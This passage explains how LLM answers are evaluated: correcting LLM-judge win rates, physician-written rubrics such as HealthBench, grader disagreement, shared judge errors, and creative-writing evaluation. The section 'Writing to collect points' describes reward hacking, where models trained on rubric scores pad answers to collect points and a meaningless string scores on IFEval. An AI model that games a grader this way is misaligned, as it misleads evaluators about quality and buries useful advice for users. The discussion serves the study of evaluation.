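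The company can also leave the judge as it is and correct the win rate. Suppose a housing lawyer judges a random 200 of the 1,000 pairs and prefers each version in 100 of them. The LLM judge chose B in 74 of the pairs in which the lawyer preferred B, and in 34 of those in which the lawyer preferred A. The estimated share of pairs in which the lawyer would prefer B is

(0.54 − 0.34) / (0.74 − 0.34) = 0.50

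The correction removes B's lead but magnifies any error in the 74% and the 34%, so the result has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The lawyer's 200 verdicts alone give the same 50% with a margin of about 7 points. Better statistical methods combine both sets of verdicts, but this judge is so inaccurate that its 1,000 verdicts add only about as much information as 30 more from the lawyer. If the judge agreed with the lawyer 90% of the time, its verdicts would add as much as about 210 more from the lawyer.

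## Scoring by checklist

Before either version answers, the housing lawyer could also write down what a good reply to the tenant should contain. A judge would then mark each answer against this rubric instead of choosing between two answers. This replaces the broad question "Is this good advice?" with narrow ones, such as "Does it tell the tenant to check the lease?" Two people who disagree about whether the advice is good may well agree about whether it tells the tenant to check the lease.

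### How HealthBench calculates a score

Much of the evidence about rubrics comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model under test replies to the last message in each conversation. A second model, GPT-4.1, then marks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

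Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The questions they used had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. The grader marks every criterion as met or not met, and the score is

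(points for all criteria met, including negative points) / (sum of the positive points)

A reply that earns 14 of 24 possible points but also triggers an 8-point penalty scores (14 − 8) / 24, or 25%.

Unlike a pairwise comparison, checklist scoring records the size of a difference, so the company could see whether B's wins were small and its losses large. That helps only if the points reflect what matters to users.

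Rubrics also show where an answer falls short. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to mark Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. For some questions, the physicians who wrote the criteria had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. The physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot replies, so the low completeness may partly reflect the format of a search summary, but the harmful claims are a problem in any format.

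### Two answers to the tenant

Suppose the lawyer writes seven criteria for the tenant's question about the 15% rent increase. One answer is a long guide that opens by advising the tenant to sign the new lease quickly to keep the flat. The other is short and tells the tenant not to sign yet, to check the lease and the local limit on rent increases, and to offer 5% if the increase is legal. It ends with a two-sentence message to send to the landlord.

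| Criterion | Points | Long guide | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that limits on increases depend on location | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the tenant to check the lease | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests offering a smaller increase | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains notice periods | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compares the increase with the cost of moving | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Names a source of free advice | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the tenant to stop paying rent | −8 | 0 | 0 |
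| Total out of 24 | | 24 (100%) | 14 (58%) |

Where this tenant lives, signing means accepting the new rent, so a tenant who follows the long guide in order would give up the dispute before reaching the advice on how to win it. A sensible reader would prefer the short answer. The lawyer anticipated one dangerous piece of advice, about withholding rent, but not the advice to sign. The lawyer also didn't anticipate the message to the landlord, so it earns no points, though it may be the most useful part of either answer.

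Adding a criterion for the bad advice wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even the heaviest penalty on HealthBench's scale, 10 points, would only lower the long guide's score to 14 points, which is a tie. When points are added up, several small merits can make up for a serious mistake. The lawyer could instead rule that an answer with such a mistake fails whatever else it contains. The criterion would also need careful wording. Signing after the checks may be sensible, so penalising any advice to sign would punish good answers too.

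### Choosing the points

The lawyer gave notice periods 4 points and the cost of moving 3, but might have struggled to explain why. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench for taking its weights from human judgment without a stated rationale. It proposes generating criteria automatically from authoritative medical guidelines instead, so that others can check the source of each one. This is attractive where good guidelines exist. Housing law could supply some of the tenant's criteria in the same way, but no guideline sets how much a polite letter should count relative to an explanation of notice periods.

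Equal weights avoid the argument over points, but they treat a missing courtesy and a missed emergency alike. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, chose equal weights for a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and exactly 30 criteria per case. They acknowledge that this ignores differences in severity. They also worried that an answer could collect scattered points while omitting essential steps, so they added a threshold. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria scores

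(s − 9) / 21 if s is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

They based the threshold on physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average, or 34%.

The formula's threshold is meant to discourage inadequate answers, but it can reward an inconsistent assistant. An assistant that meets 10 criteria every time scores 1/21, or about 5%. One that alternates between 5 and 15 meets the same number on average but scores 14%, because its good answers raise its average score more than its poor ones lower it.

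The physicians' 34% also raises doubts about the criteria. The 11 models in the study met between 39.6% and 52.1%, and the main grader was fairly strict. The physicians may have answered poorly, or 30 criteria may cover much more than a busy doctor would tell a patient. A higher score could then mean that an answer is fuller but not more useful.

### Agreement on single criteria

Graders can disagree even on narrow questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks that physicians gave to models' replies. Usually two physicians marked the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

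These marks cover only the 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Criteria about a particular drug or dose may be easier to mark, so the 22.5% may not apply to the whole test. Differences between the 34 criteria explained just 4% to 7% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed, so rewriting a few vague criteria would have had a limited effect.

When a conversation omitted relevant facts or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Two lawyers could likewise agree that a reply should "address the tenant's situation" and still mark it differently because neither knows what the situation is. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference, and even missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

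The model that marks the answers seems about as reliable as a physician. On 3,000 of the marked examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight). This comparison supports using a model to apply the criteria, but it does not test whether the criteria are the right ones.

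### Current scores

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for the reasoning model o3, and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By November 2026 the test had largely stopped distinguishing between models. *InclusionMed* (2026) compared eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. The paper therefore left HealthBench out of its index and used the test's successor, HealthBench Professional.

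The newer test has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Physicians again wrote the criteria for each case, and the score includes an adjustment for length. When the test launched, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 within OpenAI's product for clinicians, while answers by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built both the test and the product, as The Decoder points out, so the product may lead partly because both are based on the same idea of a good answer.

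Later results show why separate scores are useful. The ten leading models in *InclusionMed* had a median score of 69.1 on patient communication but 47.0 on medical calculation, although few cases fell into either category. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra met almost the same share of the completeness criteria (74.1% and 73.9%), but DeepSeek met 59.4% of the medical safety criteria and GPT-6 Astra met 81.7%.

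### When the items don't add up to a preference

Even if every mark is correct, the total may not match an expert's judgment of the whole answer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* using ScholarQA-CS2, a test of systems that search scientific literature and write long reports with citations. The test averages four scores: how many of the expected points a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, how many of its claims have adequate citations, and how many of its citations support their claims. A model generates the list of expected points for each question.

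Five experts ranked reports in groups of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each group. Two experts judged each pair and gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time. The other 45.0% includes pairs where one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner, which Hwang and colleagues counted as disagreement. The test's overall score matched the experts' preferences in 51.6% of all pairs and in 62.4% of the pairs on which the experts agreed.

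In two further rounds, the experts scored the four qualities themselves before ranking the reports. Each expert's scores predicted that expert's own ranking unevenly, which suggests that a good report is not just one that does well on these four. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations. Organisation and other qualities outside the four scores also seemed to influence the experts by different amounts. Each expert judged only about 15 pairs per round, so some of these differences could be chance, but if experts really do value different things, no fixed set of weights would suit them all.

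The automatic coverage score shows that measuring an item is different from measuring quality. In the first of these rounds, with 60 pairs, it matched the experts' coverage judgments 58.3% of the time but their overall preferences only 25.0% of the time. The score captured something about coverage, but coverage did not decide the experts' rankings.

Agreement also fell when the systems were close in quality. It was substantially higher when Hwang and colleagues kept only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. A company testing a new version against the old one usually faces the harder case, because successive versions tend to be similar.

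Itemised scores have done better where there is a firmer standard for answers. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of legal questions in which scores based on criteria from a reference answer had a correlation of 0.78 with expert judgment, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. Experts marking legal work without such criteria can differ widely. When many people marked the same German law exam answers, the lowest and highest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

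### Different judges, the same mistakes

Asking several models seems a natural precaution against one misreading a criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, with human marks as the standard. The judges were three inexpensive LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted mark and no explanation. On the HealthBench examples, the LLM judges matched the human majority 70.4% to 79.6% of the time.

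The researchers then looked at Jev's 12 most confident mistakes in each of seven sets of answers. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong mark in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, given how often each judge gave that mark on similar items. For Decider's confident mistakes, the judges repeated the wrong mark in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

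Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable verdicts. Jev made 72 confident errors on answers with several human raters, and 62 of them were on items the raters disagreed on. But the judges also shared errors on items where all the raters agreed, and more expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes.

This explains why a panel did no better than its best member. A majority of three can correct one judge only when the other two are right. Suppose the best judge is wrong on 25 of 100 criteria, and at least one of the others makes the same mistake on 22 of them. The majority then corrects only 3. If the other two are both wrong on 3 criteria that the best judge marked correctly, the panel gains nothing. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge saved money on most sets of answers but gained at most 2.7 percentage points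 over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct marks to choose the cut-off for uncertainty.

Panels may help more with overall marks than with yes-or-no criteria. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite a comparison of 27 models on German law exams in which pooling several models raised agreement with examiners by up to 0.15 on a kappa scale. This may be because averaging marks cancels out differences in strictness, whereas a vote on a yes-or-no criterion can't correct a misreading that all the judges share.

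### Writing to collect points

Training a model on rubric scores rewards it for mentioning anything that might be on the list. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of earning 5 points and a 1% chance of triggering an 8-point penalty. On average it adds 0.20 × 5 − 0.01 × 8, or 0.92 points, so including it raises the expected score even though it is usually useless. Twenty such sentences would raise the score further, but the tenant would have to search a page of text for the one thing to do today. Zhou and Shbita's experiment, in which a meaningless string earned points on IFEval, shows an extreme case of the same weakness.

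HealthBench Professional's length adjustment reduces this incentive, and it may affect the ranking of leading models. Before adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 met 84.2% of the completeness criteria in *InclusionMed* and GPT-6 Astra met 73.9%. On the adjusted scores, GPT-6 Astra was ahead in four of five kinds of clinical work. It also did better on several other types of criteria, so length probably explains only part of its lead.

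An adjustment can also be unfair, because some questions need long answers. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on a Chinese online medical service, instead includes a length limit in each case's rubric. This limit reflects actual use, because the service limits the length of its physicians' replies. The lawyer could similarly set a limit based on how much a tenant with a reply due tomorrow would read. But under any length limit, a model can still fill a short answer with brief mentions of every likely criterion.

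### Rubrics written by models

A rubric that applies to every prompt needs broad criteria such as "is accurate and clear", which bring back much of the original disagreement. A separate rubric for each prompt can have precise criteria but takes a lot of work. With 12 criteria for each of its 1,000 prompts, the company would need 12,000 criteria, and its judge would have to make 24,000 marks to score both versions.

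A model can write the first draft of a checklist. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), one writes three to six yes-or-no criteria from a clinical question, the patient's records and a reference answer. Its instructions are to check the reference answer before repeating its conclusions and, if a conclusion is debatable, to write criteria that reward sound reasoning instead. This is sensible, because a rubric copied from one answer would penalise other good approaches.

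*MedRealMM* adds human review. A model drafts the criteria and weights after seeing a physician's original reply, and other physicians point out missing criteria and incorrect weights until they have no more corrections. Their approval is useful evidence, but it is probably easier to correct a written criterion than to notice a missing one. For the same reason, the lawyer reviewing the seven criteria for the tenant might have approved them.

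A stricter check is whether a rubric gives a better answer a higher score. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) applied this check to rubrics for clinical notes. Clinicians picked the best and worst notes in each case, and a model scored each note three times using the rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics for 823 cases, of which 1,646 (28%) passed. The project also used rubrics written by a model, which didn't have to pass this check.

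A rubric that passes may still not separate two good notes, which is closer to the company's problem. The company could test its rubrics on pairs of answers from A and B that the lawyer has compared as a whole. If the lawyer prefers the answer with the lower total, either the lawyer has overlooked something or the rubric leaves something out. For example, the lawyer may not have noticed a false notice period, or the rubric may give no credit for a message the tenant can send.

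Adding the missing criterion would improve the rubric, but it could also bias the result. If the company adds points for ready-made messages after noticing that B often writes them, B's score will rise on the same answers in which the company noticed them. The company would need to finalize the criteria, then score both versions on prompts it didn't use to revise them.

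## Creative writing: quality, taste and originality

The housing lawyer can list much of what a reply to the tenant should contain before reading it, because the lease and local law limit what a good reply can say, but nothing comparable limits a story. Suppose one of the company's writing prompts is "Write a very short story about a rent increase." An evaluator might expect a greedy landlord, a worried tenant and an eviction, and one model writes that. Another writes a series of notes left on a fridge that gradually reveal that the landlord is the tenant's mother. The second story may be better partly because the evaluator didn't expect it, but it would lose points under a rubric that gives 5 points for a greedy landlord.

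Collecting more reference stories wouldn't solve this, because part of a story's value is its originality. A near copy of the best reference story would get the highest score for resemblance but have very little value.

Departing from expectations isn't enough either, since a random string of words departs from them completely. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) cites a standard definition from creativity research that requires a creative work to be both original and effective. An evaluator of fiction therefore has to recognise effective surprises without knowing in advance what they will be.

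### Tests borrowed from creativity research

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with human work. One solution is Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts in a field judge a work's creativity without set criteria, and their combined judgment is the measurement. The technique avoids the need to define creativity, but it assumes that experts can recognise it and will agree often enough for their combined judgment to be meaningful. If the experts share a fashion, the measurement will partly reflect that fashion.

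The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking measure a person's thinking rather than a finished work. Test-takers do tasks with many possible answers, such as finding unusual uses for an object, and are scored on fluency (the number of meaningful ideas), flexibility (how many categories the ideas cover), originality (how rare they are) and elaboration (how detailed they are). *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the tests as the most widely used for creativity, with good reliability. The tests are based on the assumption that someone who produces many varied ideas can also produce creative work. Tutone and colleagues consider this unproven even for people.

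Two of the four scores mean little for a language model. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, point out that an evaluator can change the number of ideas or the length of an answer by changing how the model generates text. For example, a model will list 200 uses for a brick if asked, so a high count doesn't make it unusual, as it would a person.

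In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues combined the two approaches in the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), a test of finished stories. Eight experts, including professors of creative writing, a novelist and a screenwriter, suggested 126 ways to assess fiction under Torrance's four headings. The researchers grouped these into 14 yes-or-no questions.

| Heading | Meaning in Torrance's tests | What the TTCW questions ask about |
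|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Number of ideas | Pacing; balance of scene and summary; metaphor, idiom and allusion; an ending that feels earned; unity |
| Flexibility | Variety of ideas | Convincing range of perspectives; balance of inner life and outward action; turns that are surprising and appropriate |
| Originality | Rarity of ideas | An idea new to the average reader; absence of clichés; originality of form |
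| Elaboration | Detail | A world believable to the senses; developed characters; meaning beneath the surface |

The TTCW uses Torrance's headings, but often for different qualities. For example, "fluency" covers five aspects of a writer's craft rather than the number of ideas. Evidence that Torrance's tests are reliable therefore has little bearing on the TTCW.

The questions avoid the main weakness of the rubric with the greedy landlord, because they ask whether a turn is surprising and appropriate without specifying the turn. But scoring a story by the number of tests it passes assumes that every test matters equally and that passing more of them makes a story more creative. A fable with one viewpoint and deliberately flat characters would fail at least two tests, however good it was.

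Ten other experts applied the test to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three models from 2023 wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged each story. They agreed moderately on individual questions (a kappa of 0.41) and more closely on total scores (a correlation of 0.69). The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of 14, compared with 30% for Claude 1.3 and 9% for ChatGPT. These figures are now out of date, and they compare fiction that a leading magazine's editors had selected with stories that no editor had chosen.

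When Chakrabarty and colleagues had the models answer the 14 questions, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. Newer models can have trouble too. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) turned the questions into scales from 1 to 10 and had three models score a large collection of stories. One model gave the maximum score in 93% of cases, so the researchers dropped it. The other two agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.206, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

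### An attempt to score stories automatically

In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could replace readers' ratings. They used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts, and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote 20 stories from a different set of prompts than the Reddit writers used. Without knowing who or what wrote the stories, 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on overall creativity and ten related qualities, such as novelty, surprise and elaboration. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored the same qualities one at a time.

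For the human-written stories, the researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This considers every pair of stories and checks whether the judge and the readers put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The version of tau they used also adjusts for ties. For surprise, tau was 0.01, which means that, ignoring ties, the judge and the readers ordered 50.5% of pairs the same way, about what chance would produce. Tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, or about 66% of pairs, and was 0.23 for overall creativity. For surprise, effectiveness, novelty and usefulness, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

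The average scores reveal another problem.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the two groups of stories about equally on most qualities, but the judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity. If the company used this judge to score stories by A and B, it would probably get only ties.

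Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, although Llama had written none of the stories. It may have rewarded polished prose, or text that resembled its own, as LLM judges tend to do in other tasks. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their surprise ratings, but the judge's did not, and its creativity scores followed elaboration most closely. *Style over Story*, by Jung, Choi and colleagues, found a similar emphasis when six models chose from 200 requirements for a story and consistently put style ahead of events, characters and setting. Choosing requirements isn't the same as judging stories, but a judge with these priorities could easily undervalue the notes on the fridge.

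Simple text statistics did no better. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear in a huge collection of web pages. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are to a language model. Stories with higher perplexity got slightly lower ratings for effectiveness (a correlation of −0.23). Unpredictable words evidently don't make a story surprising. A sentence like "The landlord was her mother" contains only ordinary words, but it can surprise readers because of what came before it.

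The near-zero result for surprise doesn't prove that models can't recognise surprise. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. If two readers' ratings of surprise correlated at 0.2, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of thousands of readers would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the average of 2.2 ratings. The judge's scores for surprise were also so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguished between stories. Nine in ten participants were native Italian speakers, and those who read in Italian saw Gemini's translations of the human stories, which may have made those stories sound more like AI. The researchers tested only one judge, Llama 3.3, which was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

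### Why some studies find better agreement

Tan and colleagues obtained much better results with a different task. Their models had to solve practical problems with everyday objects, and three people judged which of two models had considered a wider range of ideas. The researchers compared these verdicts with a measure called semantic entropy. At each step of a solution, the model writes ten possible continuations, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If P(C) is the total probability of group C, the entropy is

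H = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

Ten rewordings of one plan form a single group, with an entropy of 0. Five equally likely plans have an entropy of log 5, or about 1.6. On 50 problems, semantic entropy had a kappa of 0.56 with people's majority verdicts, compared with 0.49 for a measure based on numerical representations of meaning and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on word overlap. With so few problems, the lead over 0.49 could be chance, but all of these kappas are higher than Llama's for surprise.

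The task probably explains much of the difference. People were judging how varied the ideas were, not how good, and two ways to retrieve a key from a drain are clearly different plans. It is much harder to judge whether a twist in a story is satisfying. Other researchers originally used semantic entropy to detect when a model was unsure of a fact, so a high value can also mean confusion. Tan and colleagues therefore use a separate panel of models to check whether the solutions work.

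The length and style of the text also matter. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. Five people and seven models rated each text on the same qualities. On the human-written texts, the models' average rank correlation with people was 0.40 for originality and 0.35 for elaboration, but 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Counting words and comparing texts by topic cost much less and worked about as well as the best model for originality, fluency and elaboration, which are the qualities easiest to detect in the text itself.

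The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Modarres and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives larger numbers than Kendall's tau for the same data. The result for creativity on the Reddit stories was a tau of 0.23, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.34. The average for creativity on the human-written Persian texts was also 0.34.

Judges may also do better when they compare stories than when they score each one alone. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the TTCW by comparing each story with a reference story. The reference is a standard of quality, so a story doesn't have to resemble it. Liu and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 75% for this method at deciding which of two stories is more creative, equivalent to a tau of 0.5 if there are no ties. But Modarres and colleagues found that comparison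 made their judges less reliable, because the verdicts depended heavily on the choice of reference.

A judge could score well on an easy set of pairs just by preferring magazine fiction to ChatGPT's stories from 2023. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) made the task harder with 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length and factual accuracy, so that they differed only in subjective qualities. Standard reward models chose the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, both close to guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable to some extent. Accuracy varied widely by genre, and some models did far worse than guessing in some of them. A judge that is reliable on comic verse may therefore be unreliable on short stories.

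Training a judge specifically on fiction may help. *LitBench*, by Fein, Russo and colleagues, provides 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training and another 2,480 for testing. Modarres and colleagues cite it as evidence that specialised reward models can beat general LLM judges. A model trained on these pairs presumably learns what Reddit's users like, which may differ from what other readers want.

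High agreement among models is much weaker evidence. *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) had models rate the cultural, emotional and philosophical depth of 100 stories, including 50 literary classics. Agreement between ratings exceeded 94%, and the models consistently ranked classics above pulp fiction and pulp fiction above AI stories. But they gave nearly the same scores based on a story's title and reputation as they did based on its text. A model can score *The Metamorphosis* highly from Kafka's reputation without assessing the text, but a new story by version B has no reputation to rely on.

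### Expert readers and general readers

Human readers can also reach opposite verdicts on the same kind of writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and people with a Master of Fine Arts, an advanced creative writing degree, imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. In one condition, the models received instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

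The readers were 28 people with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
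| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

With prompted AI, general readers and MFA-trained readers disagreed about which writing was better. A panel would have chosen the AI passage 54% of the time if it had nine general readers for every MFA-trained reader, but 42% of the time if it had equal numbers of each. A win rate for fiction therefore can't be interpreted if a company doesn't report who its raters are.

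The paper describes the MFA-trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, which sounds more extreme than 73% to 27%. The larger figure comes from dividing the odds of choosing one passage by the odds of choosing the other. This squares the ratio between the two percentages, so a ratio of 2.7 becomes more than 7.

Experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Their kappa for the quality of prompted AI was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. If each group had split its choices evenly, two experts would have agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers 54%. Part of the reason may be that experts noticed the habits of AI prose. A detection program classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, and the MFA-trained experts tended to reject passages with high detection scores, partly because of their clichés. General readers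 didn't penalise such passages.

Detecting AI can't fully explain the experts' agreement, because the program flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, yet the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67. They seem to share a standard that also applies to other features of prose. It is harder to say whether that standard reflects expertise or a common education. The same MFA-trained people wrote the human passages, though nobody judged their own, and a writing programme may teach people to value the kind of prose it teaches them to write.

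Other evidence suggests that experts and general readers judge writing by different standards. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled which features of a text predicted each reader's judgments in five collections of ratings. Most general readers fell into one group and most critics and other literary experts into another, with literature students spread across both. The collections contained different stories, which may account for some of the split. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that an LLM judge's scores for novelty predicted the preferences of both experts and crowds, while scores for pragmaticality, roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context, predicted only the crowd's.

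In that study, even the Creativity Index predicted experts' preferences, but in the work by Tutone and colleagues it was almost unrelated to general readers' ratings. An automatic measure can look useless or moderately useful depending on whose judgment it is compared with. A company whose assistant writes bedtime stories has little reason to follow MFA graduates' preferences, but one that sells software to novelists might give them more weight.

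### What readers say they like and what they choose

Even general readers vary widely in which texts they prefer, and a single average doesn't show this. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people completed a survey about their reading and then chose the text they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The texts were passages of about 150 words from novels, poems, online fiction and AI-written stories. Three people judged each set of pairs, and their average kappa was only 0.14. Agreement was no better than chance in some groups, and the highest kappa was 0.38.

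For each person, the researchers trained a small language model on 90 of that person's choices and tested it on the other ten. These personal models predicted 75.8% of choices correctly. A pooled model, which predicted the majority choice of each group of three readers, was right 67.7% of the time, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini without examples. Chung and colleagues conclude that developers can model personal taste with as few as 15 choices per person.

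The 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, which depends heavily on luck when there are only ten test pairs. Someone who guessed at random and kept the best of ten independent attempts would average 74%. Successive versions of one model make similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could account for much of the apparent advantage over the pooled model. The pooled model had about 200 pairs in each test, so choosing its best round raised its score much less.

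The survey asked people about their reading habits, motives and favourite genres, and how important they found 12 qualities such as rich characters and surprising plots. Their answers were of limited use in predicting their choices. A model of all the readers that included these answers didn't reliably predict better than one that learned from a single reader's choices alone. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in ratings of chatbot answers, where people's general priorities did little to predict which concrete features they rewarded.

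Readers may still know their own tastes. A random 150-word passage can't contain a full plot or show how a character develops, so a reader who loves intricate plots had almost no chance to choose one. The experiment is better evidence about taste in prose style. To learn a user's taste in style, the company would probably do better to show them a few pairs of opening paragraphs than to ask which genres they like.

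### Why originality belongs to a set of answers

All these methods involve judging one story at a time, or two side by side, so they can miss repetition across many stories. Suppose 30 pupils each ask an assistant for a metaphor about time, and 24 of them receive some version of "time is a river". Any one of those answers might deserve a good mark, but a teacher who read all 30 would find them repetitive.

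In the formula for Δ, an answer's worth depends on the prompt, the user and the user's situation. Originality also depends on what other people have written or received, including answers the rater never sees. If B gives the same best metaphor every time and A chooses among ten that are almost as good, B will tend to win pairwise comparisons.

Repetition doesn't always matter. Someone who needs one line for a birthday card may be happy with a metaphor that thousands of others received, provided the reader hasn't seen it too often. Repetition matters more to an editor choosing among submissions, or to a user who asks for ten ideas and gets the same idea reworded ten times.

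To measure repetition, an evaluator has to collect many answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues, whose Infinity-Chat dataset also contains the human ratings described earlier, did this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 25 models and 100 open-ended prompts. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processed every answer. The researchers compared two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

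similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The researchers averaged it over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and prompt.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising for models from one developer. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who repeatedly read such answers will begin to think alike, but their experiment measured only the models' answers.

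### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar two answers to the same prompt are when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues mentioned that randomly paired answers, usually to different prompts, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But two metaphors about time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a thief, will still be much more similar than a metaphor and a recipe, because they have the same topic and format and probably similar lengths.

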